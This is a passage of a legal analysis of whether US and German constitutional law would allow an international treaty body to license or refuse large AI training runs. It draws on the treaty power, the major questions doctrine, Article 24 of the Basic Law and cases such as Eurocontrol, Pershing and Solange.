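| Treaty | Only the President and two-thirds of the Senate | The Treaty Clause alone authorises this kind of delegation |

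McGinnis prefers the treaty model. In 1988, he argued for the Justice Department that giving binational trade panels direct domestic effect would violate the Appointments Clause. Under his later theory, using a treaty could avoid that objection. The theory doesn't cover those panels because Congress approved them by ordinary legislation.

He argues mainly from history. In the eighteenth century, countries used treaties to form confederations as well as alliances. The Articles of Confederation, which joined the thirteen American states before the Constitution, were a treaty among sovereign states, and some of the powers they created bound individuals directly.

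The Jay Treaty of 1794 with Britain then created commissions to settle several disputes, including one over debts Americans owed from before the Revolution. The commissions' judgments were "conclusive", although the Senate had approved only a minority of the debt commissioners. Alexander Hamilton defended the treaty in January 1796. He wrote that the treaty power covered every kind of agreement usual among nations, that the same power under the Articles had created "tribunals unknown to our Constitutions and laws", and that the two-thirds vote was the safeguard. When Congress later debated funding the treaty, Congressman John Page still complained that the commissioners amounted to a new supreme court of appeals inside the United States.

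The Jay Treaty is good evidence that the framers' generation accepted international tribunals, but weaker evidence for a licensing body, because it obliged the US government, not the individual debtors, to pay whatever the debt commission awarded. In 1907, governments proposed an international court to hear appeals from national courts about ships captured in war. President William Taft objected that no treaty could transfer American judicial power to a tribunal unknown to the Constitution, according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*. The compromise similarly let claimants seek damages from the United States instead of asking the international court to overturn an American judgment. Refusing a licence would go further than either arrangement by forbidding a private company to use its own computers.

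McGinnis also argues that the United States should need broader agreement before creating an international body, because voters have little control over it once it exists. A two-thirds Senate vote usually requires support from both parties. He estimates that this is appreciably but not hugely harder to achieve than passing ordinary legislation, which often needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a minority's opposition. He also hopes the two-thirds requirement would lead other countries to offer better institutions, such as a council of member states that could overrule the body's officials.

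However, McGinnis's theory would rule out some designs that look safe. One example is a Senate-approved treaty that binds the United States only internationally, followed by a statute ordering a US agency to deny a licence whenever the treaty body refuses approval. McGinnis thinks Congress cannot convert an international delegation into a domestic one, because doing so would bypass the Senate's two-thirds vote. Under his theory, the treaty itself would have to give refusals the force of American law. Congress would probably still need to set the penalties, since the usual view is that a treaty cannot create a crime by itself.

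McGinnis would let Congress enact a particular international decision after seeing it. That could work for an occasional change to the FLOP threshold, but Congress could hardly vote on every company's training run.

### Whether a treaty can change the Constitution's structure

Critics of the treaty model can argue that the Treaty Clause is one part of the Constitution and does not let the President and Senate suspend the other parts. The Supreme Court has not resolved this question, but three of its cases are relevant.

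*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) upheld a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrate between Canada and the United States, along with the federal law that Congress passed after it. Before the treaty, lower courts had struck down a similar federal hunting law as beyond Congress's powers. Missouri argued that a treaty could not authorize Congress to regulate a matter that belonged to the states. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the treaty violated no "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, and he refused to find an implied limit in the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

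*Holland* therefore shows that a treaty can extend federal power at the states' expense. Congress has little need for such a treaty to regulate AI, because its power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers a $25 million training run. Supporters of the treaty body must instead show that a treaty can give federal power to people who could not otherwise hold it. *Holland* did not consider that question, and the Appointments Clause is express constitutional text. It is in the same sentence of Article II as the Treaty Clause, so it is awkward to read the Treaty Clause as permission to ignore it.

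In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the military could not try a civilian dependant for a capital crime in peacetime. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. Under an agreement with Britain, an American military court tried her without a jury and convicted her of murder. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that the United States cannot use an international agreement to exercise power "without observing constitutional prohibitions", because that would amend the Constitution in a way it does not authorise. Two other justices agreed with the result only for capital cases.

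*Reid* protects individual rights against international agreements, but it did not decide whether the Appointments Clause or the limits on delegation also count as prohibitions on such agreements. McGinnis accepts that a treaty cannot violate the Bill of Rights, because those amendments came later and restricted the original powers, including the treaty power. This distinction does not fit Black's opinion very well. Black also relied on Article III's jury trial guarantee, which was in the original Constitution, and his concern that treaties could informally amend the Constitution applies equally to the rest of the original text.

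The third case, *Bond v. United States* (2014), involved the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Convention's implementing statute. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime. The Court therefore did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed Congress to cover it, and it left *Holland* in place.

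Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have gone further. Scalia and Thomas thought *Holland* was wrong to say that a treaty can expand Congress's legislative power, and all three thought the treaty power covers only matters of genuinely international concern. *An Intersubjective Treaty Power* defends a version of this limit. Prakash (2015), in *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution*, finds no limit on treaties' subjects but thinks the Constitution's other constraints still apply.

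An AI treaty could probably meet the international-concern test, because its purpose would be to prevent harm that crosses borders. The government would find it harder to justify a rule that covered very small projects. The 2025 draft requires approval for projects that use 10²² FLOP or more, so it could cover a university laboratory whose model poses no obvious danger abroad.

Justia reports that the Supreme Court has apparently never held a treaty unconstitutional. A court might therefore hesitate to strike down one that two-thirds of the Senate had approved, and the present Court takes historical arguments like McGinnis's seriously. But to uphold the treaty, a court would have to extend *Holland* from the powers of the states to the structure of the federal government and read *Reid* narrowly. The Senate's vote would be reliable evidence that the United States meant to delegate the power,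 but it would not be enough to show that the Constitution allowed it.

### Agreements that rest on old statutes

A President who could not get 67 senators to approve a treaty might rely on an existing statute instead. This is risky because, under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive branch exercises a power of great economic or political significance. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not let the government cancel $430 billion in student debt.

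*Major Questions About International Agreements*, in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, warns that the major questions doctrine endangers agreements based on broad grants of power. A company could challenge the President's authority to make the agreement or an agency's authority to carry it out. The article argues that courts should not apply the doctrine to such agreements. Congress cannot give precise instructions when the outcome depends on what another government will accept, and a ruling against an existing agreement could put the United States in breach of international law. Courts have also traditionally treated foreign relations differently from domestic matters.

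In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute, did not authorize President Trump's emergency tariffs, although the government had told the Court that agreements it reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and they treated the enormous stakes as a reason to doubt that the statute authorized the tariffs. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

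The case did not settle whether the doctrine has an exception for foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute. Roberts and two colleagues rejected an exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but they left open whether one exists for other foreign-affairs powers. A President could argue that controlling dangerous technology is closer to national security than taxing imports. The company could answer that regulating domestic business also belongs to Congress.

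IEEPA would be a poor basis for an AI licence. It lets the President use "licenses" to control transactions in an emergency, but only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved. If an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas, there might be no such foreign interest.

The Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure supplies for national defence, is another candidate. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider it weak authority because its purpose is to make resources available, not to restrict their use. They conclude that no existing agency can license advanced AI generally and that Congress would have to grant that power. Even a new licensing statute might not be enough if it did not mention the treaty body, because a court could find that Congress had authorised an agency to decide applications but not to promise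 to follow someone else's decisions.

### Rights that apply whoever issues the licence

Even if the Senate approved the treaty, Congress passed a precise statute, and the courts rejected every structural objection, the company would still have constitutional rights. Under *Reid*, an international agreement cannot remove them.

The First Amendment's protection of speech is the least predictable of these limits. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train models, because people use code to communicate ideas, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Requiring a licence to train a model might therefore count as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government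 has to justify a refusal.

The 2025 draft, which Scher also co-wrote, would do badly on this test because it gives its inspectors none of these duties. The second MIRI draft is better on speed because it sets a thirty-day deadline.

The government could respond that it is regulating what the company's computers do, regardless of the ideas the code expresses. Courts have upheld restrictions on software for this reason, and Mark and Scher note that courts may not require all the safeguards if a rule is content-neutral. This argument seems fairly strong for a limit on computation. It is weaker if the treaty body refuses to allow a training run because of what the finished model might output, although a court could still accept a narrow rule against outputs such as instructions for making biological weapons.

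To decide whether a procedure is fair enough to satisfy due process, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. A company usually needs more than a hope of receiving a benefit to claim due process protection, so its claim would be modest before it had a licence and stronger afterwards. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable.

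Under this reasoning, the company would have a better claim if the treaty body paused an approved run than if it refused the original application. The government can act before a hearing in an emergency, as when it seizes spoiled food, so an immediate pause might be lawful if the company could contest it soon afterwards. The company could also demand an impartial decision-maker, and it would have an obvious objection to an inspector who works for a rival government. A lower FLOP threshold that applied to everyone would be harder to challenge, because the government does not generally owe each affected company a hearing before it changes a general rule.

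These rights offer little protection if no court can hear the case. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives international organisations designated by the President the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), farmers and fishermen in India sued a development lender over pollution from a power plant it had financed. The Supreme Court held that such organisations have no more immunity under the Act than foreign governments have today, so people can sue them over some commercial activities. That exception would probably not help the AI company, because deciding who may train a model is a regulatory activity rather than a commercial one.

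A treaty can also grant broader immunity than the Act. After United Nations peacekeepers were blamed for bringing cholera to Haiti, victims sued the UN in New York. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2016, even though the victims argued that the UN had failed to provide the alternative means of settling claims that its own treaty required.

The company could sue the American agency that enforced the refusal, since the treaty body's immunity does not protect the agency. For the lawsuit to be useful, Congress would have to let the court examine the reasons for the refusal and, if the refusal was unlawful, order the agency to disregard it. The court would also need evidence, but the 1945 Act makes an international organisation's archives inviolable, so the treaty should require the body to give the agency a record that a judge can see.

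## Transfers of sovereign powers under Article 24 of the German Basic Law

Article 24(1) of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) provides that the Federation "may, by a law, transfer sovereign powers to international organisations." The US Constitution has no equivalent clause, which is partly why American lawyers argue about delegation, appointments and the treaty power.

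Suppose a company in Germany needs a treaty body's approval for a 5 × 10²³ FLOP training run, and the body refuses. To win in a German court, the company would have to show that parliament never properly authorised the transfer of licensing power, or that the transfer violated the Basic Law's constitutional identity, the core that not even an amendment can change. Showing that foreigners made the decision would not be enough.

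The first argument depends on what counts as a transfer and how precisely parliament must describe it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed both questions in the early 1980s, in cases about airspace charges and nuclear missiles.

### Why Germany made transfers easy

The drafters of the Basic Law deliberately made it easy to transfer sovereign powers. Kokott's *The Basic Law at 60* quotes Carlo Schmid, one of the most influential drafters, as saying in 1948 that no other constitution in the world made it so easy to surrender such powers to international organisations. Germany was under Allied occupation, and the drafters hoped that a united Europe would protect it from another war and another dictatorship. Vranes's *German Constitutional Foundations of, and Limitations to, EU Integration* says that people also saw this openness as Germany's way back into the international order.

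The drafters may not have imagined an international body giving orders to German companies. Kokott suggests that the experts who prepared the first draft could have been thinking of the League of Nations, which depended on voluntary cooperation between governments.

A transfer of sovereign powers under Article 24(1) needs only an ordinary federal statute, whereas amending the Basic Law takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The Bundesrat gets nine weeks to comment on a transfer bill, and the government cannot shorten this period by calling the matter urgent. Otherwise the normal legislative procedure applies. Transfers to the European Union fall under Article 23, which requires the Bundesrat's consent. Unlike Article 24, McGinnis would require a two-thirds vote, in the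 Senate, before the United States could transfer sovereign powers to an international body.

### Transfers, treaty promises and collective security

Vranes explains that sovereign powers are the state's powers to regulate legal relationships by making laws, administering them and deciding cases. Refusing a company a licence is an example of administering laws. Under the usual definition of a transfer, Germany gives up its exclusive claim to govern some matter on its territory and lets law from another source apply there directly.

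The word "transfer" is a little misleading. Schiffbauer (2016) argues in *Über Hoheitsrechte und deren »Übertragbarkeit«* that Germany only confers sovereign powers, and that the Bundestag must always be able to take them back by passing another act.

Most treaties do not transfer sovereign powers. If Germany promises other countries that it will ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the ban comes from a German statute and German officials enforce it. Such promises fall under Article 59(2), which requires parliament to consent, by a federal statute called an act of approval, to any treaty that regulates Germany's political relations or concerns a subject of federal legislation. An AI treaty would almost certainly need this consent. Parliament can accept or reject the treaty, but Article 59(2) gives it no power to direct the negotiations or to make the government withdraw later.

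A single statute can both approve a treaty under Article 59(2) and transfer sovereign powers under Article 24(1). But if it only approves commitments between governments, it may not authorise an international body to govern anyone in Germany.

Article 24(2) separately lets Germany join "a system of mutual collective security" to maintain peace, and accept limits on its sovereign powers when it does. This seems a weak basis for an AI treaty, although supporters might rely on it because they want to prevent a catastrophe and the 2025 draft permits military action against violators as a last resort. A collective security system protects its members from attack, and a state that accepts limits on its own conduct has not clearly agreed to let an international body decide a company's license application. A cautious government would therefore use Article 24(1).

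### Eurocontrol's charges

In 1960, Germany and five other countries created Eurocontrol to organise air traffic control above 7,500 metres. It could charge aircraft operators for the service, and in 1971 it set its tariffs and made them payable in Brussels. Several air tourism companies objected to their bills. Germany's highest administrative court held that only Belgian courts could hear the dispute, so the companies complained to the Constitutional Court that the Basic Law guaranteed them access to a German court.

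In *Eurocontrol I* (1981), the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the companies' complaints. The guarantee they relied on covers only acts of German public authority, and the court held that Eurocontrol exercised a public authority of its own. Its charges were sovereign acts because it set them unilaterally and the companies had to pay. Article 24(1) gives the legislature broad discretion over whether to transfer a power, how much of it to transfer, and how to organise the receiving institution. This discretion includes deciding which courts hear disputes, and the court was satisfied that the Belgian courts offered effective protection.

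The case also raised the question of whether Eurocontrol could use some of its charging powers when its founding convention did not expressly grant them, which matters more for AI licensing. Individual countries had kept control of the airspace below 7,500 metres. In 1970, their governments agreed that Eurocontrol should collect one combined charge for the upper and lower airspace. The Bundestag passed no separate act approving these agreements, and the transport minister put them into effect by order.

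The Federal Constitutional Court held that the words "by a law" require a statute. A transfer changes how the constitution distributes power and so amends it in substance, which a minister cannot do by order. But international organisations develop in stages, and the court did not require a new statute for each stage. The original act of approval covers a later step if the founding treaty already laid out that step specifically enough. The more technical the new power is, and the more it simply helps the organisation do its existing job, the less it needs another statute. An essential change to the programme that parliament approved does require one.

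Collecting a second fee along with the first was an easy case. The Bundestag had also passed a provision in 1970 that specifically allowed Eurocontrol to collect the second fee. The convention mentioned the possibility of handing over control of the lower airspace itself, but the judges left open whether Germany would need a new statute to do so.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Eurocontrol II* (1981) concerned a programmer in Eurocontrol's Karlsruhe office who wanted to stay on after his five-year appointment ended. The German courts had held that his case belonged before a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and the Constitutional Court let this stand. It seriously doubted that Germany had transferred any sovereign powers by letting Eurocontrol manage its own staff, because Germany may never have had an exclusive claim to govern that matter. An AI treaty body's power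 over companies would engage Article 24(1), but the body could probably hire and dismiss its employees in Germany without such a transfer.

### The Pershing judgment

The missile case extended the idea of a transfer much further. In December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed to deploy new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The West German government gave its final consent in November 1983. The Bundestag debated the deployment several times and expressly approved it, but passed no statute. The Greens' parliamentary group sued, arguing that the government needed one. The group said that the 108 Pershing II missiles planned for Germany could reach as far as Moscow within about 14 minutes, and that they gave the alliance a new strategy and made war more likely.

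The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the application by seven votes to one (*Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984*, 1984). It decided only whether the government had infringed the Bundestag's rights, not whether the deployment was constitutional in every respect.

The judges first held that Article 59(2) did not apply, because it covers treaties and the government had made a unilateral declaration under an existing treaty. Requiring a statute for such declarations would shift too much control over foreign policy from the government to parliament.

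The judges reasoned that letting an ally station missiles in Germany was not in itself a transfer of sovereign powers under Article 24(1). However, permission to station them also gave the US President the right to decide on their use. He was supposed to consult the allies first, but could skip this in an emergency. While its consent lasted, Germany could not decide alone whether the missiles were fired from its territory. It had set aside an authority that had been exclusively its own. The judges called this "tantamount to a transfer of sovereign powers", although the government had denied that it was transferring anything.

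Article 24(1) permits transfers only to international organisations, not to foreign states, so the judges also had to explain why Germany had not transferred the power to the United States. They reasoned that Germany had allowed the missiles only as NATO weapons, subject to the alliance's consultations and joint plans, and that the US President could count as a "special organ" of NATO when he authorised their use within those limits.

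The judges then rejected several conditions that a narrower reading of Article 24(1) would have imposed. Germany may make a transfer that it is free to revoke. The organisation does not need the power to take measures that directly affect individuals. The transferred power may come into use only later, or only if other conditions are met, as long as Germany's consent is an essential legal basis for using it. Germany does not need a veto, "at least for this very politically sensitive area". The judges did not decide whether Germany could transfer a power over which it would have no influence, or accept worse terms than similar states, because neither was true in NATO.

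The judges also needed a statute that authorised the transfer. They relied on two acts from 1955, by which the Bundestag had approved Germany's entry into NATO and the presence of foreign forces. Neither act mentioned medium-range missiles, but the North Atlantic Treaty provided for a progressively more integrated defence, and the judges considered this programme specific enough. They reasoned that how much detail a treaty needs depends on its subject, and that detailed rules about weapons and command structures would soon be obsolete. The Bundestag had also known in 1955 that there were nuclear weapons in Germany and had expressed no reservation about them. The Greens claimed that the new missiles changed NATO's strategy, but the judges found that even if this were true, NATO was still a defensive alliance, so its programme had not fundamentally changed.

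### Mahrenholz's dissent

Justice Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz thought the government had needed a statute under both articles. He agreed that parliament need not approve each step of a programme, but he did not think the North Atlantic Treaty contained one. NATO's council could generally only make recommendations, and each member decided for itself how to help an ally under attack. He also thought the majority had misused the Eurocontrol precedent, because that case concerned a narrow technical power to collect a fee, which was hardly comparable to authority to fire nuclear missiles from German soil.

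Mahrenholz also objected, more broadly, that the majority had left almost no limit on what the government could agree to. If any measure that serves a defensive alliance falls within the programme, the government could agree to Pershing missiles and later to neutron bombs under the same two acts. He noted that Article 80(1) of the Basic Law is stricter about domestic delegation, because parliament must specify the content, purpose and scope of any power it gives a minister to make regulations. He saw no reason to accept vaguer instructions when power is transferred abroad and is harder to correct.

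His criticism of the 1955 acts is persuasive. It is hard to believe that the legislators meant to approve a weapon whose qualities, as he put it, nobody could then have imagined. His claim that weapons technology changes slowly enough for parliament to keep up is less convincing, at least if the same argument has to work for AI.

### How much wider the 1984 definition is

Under the usual definition, the missile decision would not have been a transfer, because the government's consent did not subject anyone in Germany to foreign rules or NATO orders. The judges still required a loss of exclusive authority but dropped the requirement that outside law apply directly.

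The wider definition means that more agreements need a statute under Article 24(1), but the Bundestag gained little from it in practice. The judges ruled that Article 24(1) covered the missiles, then found the necessary statute in two acts that were almost thirty years old.

The wider definition also needs a limit. Nearly every treaty stops Germany from deciding something entirely on its own, and if that counted as a transfer, Article 59(2) would have hardly any ordinary treaties left to govern separately. A workable reading is that Germany transfers a power when it gives an organisation a decision that can take effect in Germany without any further German decision. The US President could have ordered a launch without any German official acting. By contrast, when Germany promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, it gave up an option but did not let anyone else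 act in its place.

### Three versions of the AI licence

The company's training run can now go through both definitions. Much depends on what happens in German law when the treaty body says no.

| What the treaty body can do | Transfer on the usual definition? | Transfer on the 1984 reasoning? | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the company directly | Yes | Yes | Articles 24(1) and 59(2) |
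| Bind only the German state, which must then refuse the licence | No | Arguable | Article 59(2); Article 24(1) advisable |
| Object to a German licence, so that it cannot take effect | Yes | Yes | Articles 24(1) and 59(2) |
| Object to a German licence, leaving Germany free to issue it anyway | No | No | Article 59(2) |

If the treaty body licenses the company directly, it acts much like Eurocontrol, because it makes a unilateral decision that a private company must obey and German law provides the penalty. Parliament would have to authorise this under Article 24(1), but could do so by an ordinary majority. An American court would still have to ask whether Congress may give executive power to people whom no American official appointed, while Article 24(1) largely settles the equivalent question in Germany.

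The 2025 draft is a harder case than a typical international agency, because American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether the company may train its model. Article 24(1) does not allow Germany to transfer powers to the United States and China. The government could try to describe the inspectors as special organs of the coalition, as the judges described the US President in the 1984 Pershing judgment. But the President was acting within an alliance that Germany belonged to, under joint plans and with a duty to consult. Under the draft, Germany would have no say in whether the inspectors sign and, unlike the United States and China, might have no seat on the Executive Council. The judges set such circumstances aside, so their judgment is not a safe basis for the draft. An agency with its own staff and a council on which Germany could expect some representation would fit Article 24(1)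 much better.

In the second version, the treaty body tells Germany that approving the training run would breach the treaty, and a German agency then refuses the licence under a German statute. Germany clearly needs an act of approval under Article 59(2), but whether it also needs Article 24(1) is uncertain. The company could argue that Germany no longer has sole control over which models are trained on its territory, and that the Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar loss of control sufficient in 1984. The government could answer that the company is not affected until a German official acts, and that Germany could still issue the licence and accept the international consequences.

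The government has the better argument if the German agency can decide differently from the treaty body. If the German statute instead requires the agency to refuse whenever the treaty body does, the agency only passes on that body's decision. A court could then reasonably treat the arrangement as a transfer, even though the agency formally issues the refusal. Since one statute can satisfy both articles and the majority required is usually the same, the Bundestag would lose little by invoking Article 24(1) as a precaution. It might need to do so anyway if the treaty let international inspectors enter German data centres or order a pause on their own authority.

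In the third version, a German agency grants the licence and the treaty body may object. If an objection stops the licence from taking effect, the body has a veto over the company in German law. That veto would be a transfer even if the body seldom used it and the company usually dealt only with German officials, because the judges in 1984 found a transfer even though the power to fire the missiles might never be used. To avoid Article 24(1), the treaty would have to leave the German agency free to reject the objection after considering it.

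### Whether the programme covers a new threshold

Suppose Germany has joined a treaty that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires a licence for smaller ones. Two years later, the treaty body lowers the ceiling to 10²³ FLOP, which bans a company's run that previously needed only a licence. The company argues that the Bundestag agreed to the old ceiling and never voted on the new one.

The company should win if the treaty gave the body no power to change the ceiling. Such a power would be new and significant, because it determines which projects are legal. If the treaty did include the power, the Bundestag transferred it along with the rest, and the body does not need a new German statute each time it changes the ceiling. The dispute would then be about whether the treaty described the power specifically enough.

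A treaty could name the danger the ceiling is meant to prevent and add the limits that Congress could set, which are a fixed range and a condition for lowering the ceiling. Such a treaty would satisfy the Eurocontrol test, and probably Mahrenholz as well, since it would come close to specifying content, purpose and scope.

The 2025 draft gives less guidance, because it sets no range for the Director-General's emergency changes. The 1984 majority might still accept this, because AI training changes quickly, a fixed number could soon be obsolete, and the general aim of preventing superintelligence is clear. But the majority was dealing with defence, where the court reviews the government's assessments only for manifest arbitrariness, and the missile deployment imposed no duties on private companies. Eurocontrol did impose duties on them, but the added power was only to collect a fee. Neither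 precedent therefore covers a broad, adjustable power to prohibit what a company does with its own computers. Schiffbauer also reads the law more strictly than the 1984 judgment suggests, since he thinks the act of parliament must define the exact framework of the powers it confers.

Some changes would go beyond the programme under any of these tests. The Bundestag would have to vote again if the treaty body began to license the use of finished models or research on new algorithms. Setting a very low threshold could also require a new vote, because a treaty that parliament approved to control a few large developers would become a different programme if it reached ordinary university projects.

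The Executive Council's members can amend the 2025 draft without Germany's agreement. If an amendment changed the programme in essential respects, the original German statute would not cover it. Germany might then be bound to other countries by a rule that its own courts would refuse to apply to the company.

The Bundestag would also have limited control over how the German government votes if Germany does have a seat. A vote to lower the ceiling is not a new treaty, so on the Federal Constitutional Court's 1984 reasoning it needs no statute under Article 59(2). Members could question ministers, use the budget or, in the extreme case, elect a new Chancellor. They could also try to write a safeguard into the act of approval, such as a rule requiring the government to ask the Bundestag before voting for a lower threshold. The court left open in 1984 how far parliament may bind the government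 in this way on foreign and defence policy.

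## German limits on transfers, and the European Union's share of the power

The Bundestag can transfer licensing power over AI training to a treaty body by ordinary statute, but the body must leave basic rights adequately protected, stay within the powers it received, and respect the core of the Basic Law that even an amendment may not change. If the body refused to license a company's 5 × 10²³ FLOP training run, the company could invoke any of these limits. It could also argue that Germany had no such power to transfer, because the European Union (EU) already held it.

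### The Solange decisions

The two leading German cases on basic rights and international organisations both began with a trade licence. In the first, a German company had a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina but used only part of it. A German authority then kept the company's deposit of about 17,000 marks, as required by the rules of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The Community's Court of Justice upheld those rules. A court in Frankfurt still thought they violated the Basic Law and referred the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

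Lawyers call the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974) Solange I, after the German for "as long as". The judges held that Article 24 does not let an international organisation change the constitution's basic structure, including its catalogue of basic rights. As long as the Community had no comparable catalogue adopted by a parliament, German courts could ask the Constitutional Court to check Community rules against German rights. The Constitutional Court would not declare a Community rule invalid, but it could forbid German authorities and courts to apply it. The exporter in the case lost because the judges found no violation of its rights.

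In Solange II (1986), a company that could not get a licence to import preserved mushrooms from Taiwan complained to the Constitutional Court. By then the Constitutional Court thought the Community's own court protected basic rights about as well as the Basic Law did. It decided to stop checking individual Community rules for as long as this remained generally true.

A new AI treaty body would have no record of protecting rights, much like the European Community in 1974. The Community earned the court's trust through years of case law. The treaty's drafters could not wait that long, so they would need to write protections for rights into the treaty.

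### A tribunal that a refused company can reach

A dispute about patents shows what those protections must include. The European Patent Office is part of an organisation that Germany and 15 other European states agreed to create in 1973. The office decides companies' applications itself, and its own boards hear appeals against its decisions. Several companies that had lost patents on appeal complained to the Constitutional Court that the boards were not proper courts.

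The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints, but its *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022) and the reasons that follow set out the minimum that Article 24(1) requires. A person whose rights the organisation may have violated must be able to have both the facts and the law reviewed. The reviewers must be independent of the officials who made the decision. They must hear the complainant, who may choose a lawyer, and their rulings must have real consequences if they find a violation. One level of appeal is enough, and the reviewers may serve fixed, renewable terms, as judges do at many international courts.

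The Federal Constitutional Court saw some reason to think the Patent Office's old appeal system was inadequate, but found that a 2016 reform had largely corrected it. Until then, the head of the appeal boards was also a vice-president of the Office and took instructions from its President, who could propose disciplinary measures against board members. The reform moved the boards into a separate unit, whose head answers only to the council of member states.

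The 2025 draft agreement would almost certainly fail this test, because only states can bring disputes under it and the Executive Council is not an independent tribunal.

A tribunal of three judges might be adequate if the Council could not dismiss them at will and they could examine the evidence, decide whether the company's code used a banned technique, and set aside an unlawful refusal. The tribunal could probably send the application back for a new decision instead of granting the licence itself. Secrecy would be harder to handle, because the minimum standard takes account of European human rights law, which requires that parties have a real opportunity to comment on the evidence, especially if it is technical and likely to decide the case. So a treaty body that relied on secret intelligence would need some way to let the company respond.

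The company also could not challenge the treaty body's refusal directly, because that is not an act of German public authority. It could challenge the act of approval, or argue that the government and the Bundestag had failed in their continuing duty to ensure that the body meets the minimum standard. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office's system of appeal inadmissible* (2023), companies based outside the EU cannot invoke the Basic Law's fundamental rights, apart from certain procedural rights in German court proceedings. An American company that rented a German data centre could therefore invoke fewer of these rights than a German company could.

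The remedy also has a gap. According to the press release, acts below the minimum standard are inapplicable in Germany. But if German law bans training without a licence, disregarding the refusal would leave the ban in place. The company would also need the court to hold that Germany cannot enforce the ban while the only route to a licence is defective. A single bad decision would not make the German act approving the treaty unconstitutional, but a structural defect in the treaty, such as the lack of any tribunal, could.

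### Acts beyond the powers that parliament transferred

In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the EU, the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that it may review whether EU institutions keep to the powers that member states gave them. Lawyers call this ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review. In its 2022 patent decision, the court applied the same approach to organisations under Article 24(1).

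Germany's Federal Constitutional Court intervenes only when an EU institution exceeds its powers in a manifest and structurally significant way. The court has rarely found such an excess, but it did so in May 2020 over the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds.

If the treaty body refused the run because it miscounted the company's FLOP, ultra vires review would not help, and the company would have to go to the treaty's tribunal. The company would have a much better case if a body with power over training began to license the use of finished models. German officials are barred from helping to carry out an ultra vires act, so they could not enforce that licensing requirement against the company, even if other countries accused Germany of breaking the treaty.

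### Constitutional identity

Article 79(3) protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy, the rule of law, the social state and the federal state. No majority in the Bundestag can transfer this core, which the court calls the Basic Law's constitutional identity.

The subject of a licence for large training runs does not by itself bring the licence close to this limit. The Lisbon judgment requires Germany to keep enough political freedom to shape economic, cultural and social conditions, particularly those that affect citizens' private lives and social security. A narrow power over a few AI developers would leave nearly all of that freedom intact.

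How the treaty body gets and uses its power could matter more. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021), a transfer could violate the principle of democracy if, for example, it lets the recipient decide how far its own powers extend, gives a blanket authorisation without the necessary safeguards, or subjects citizens to a political authority that they can neither escape nor influence on equal terms.

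The 2025 draft has all three features to some degree. The Executive Council's members can amend it without Germany's agreement, the inspectors' grounds for refusal are open-ended, and German voters have no influence over American or Chinese officials. Germany could still withdraw, but it would lose the use of its large chip clusters. In the 1984 missile case, the court left open whether Germany could transfer a power over which it had no influence. Its later decisions suggest that it would be reluctant to allow such a transfer here.

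The Lisbon judgment also shows how parliament can keep some control when a treaty changes without ratification. The Treaty of Lisbon let governments alter some voting rules and procedures by a simplified method. The judges did not require a new statute for each change if the treaty specified the matters clearly enough. But they held that the Bundestag and Bundesrat must take responsibility for such changes in another way, and they barred Germany from ratifying until a statute gave both chambers a larger role.

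These duties come from Article 23, which governs German participation in the EU, so they might not bind the Bundestag when it approves a worldwide AI treaty. The Bundestag could still adopt the same solution by requiring the German representative to get its consent before voting to lower the FLOP threshold.

### The Unified Patent Court and the two-thirds majority

An AI treaty might also need more votes than Article 24(1) requires. In 2013, most EU countries agreed to create the Unified Patent Court, which has exclusive jurisdiction over many patent disputes. The Bundestag approved the agreement unanimously in March 2017, but only about 35 members were present.

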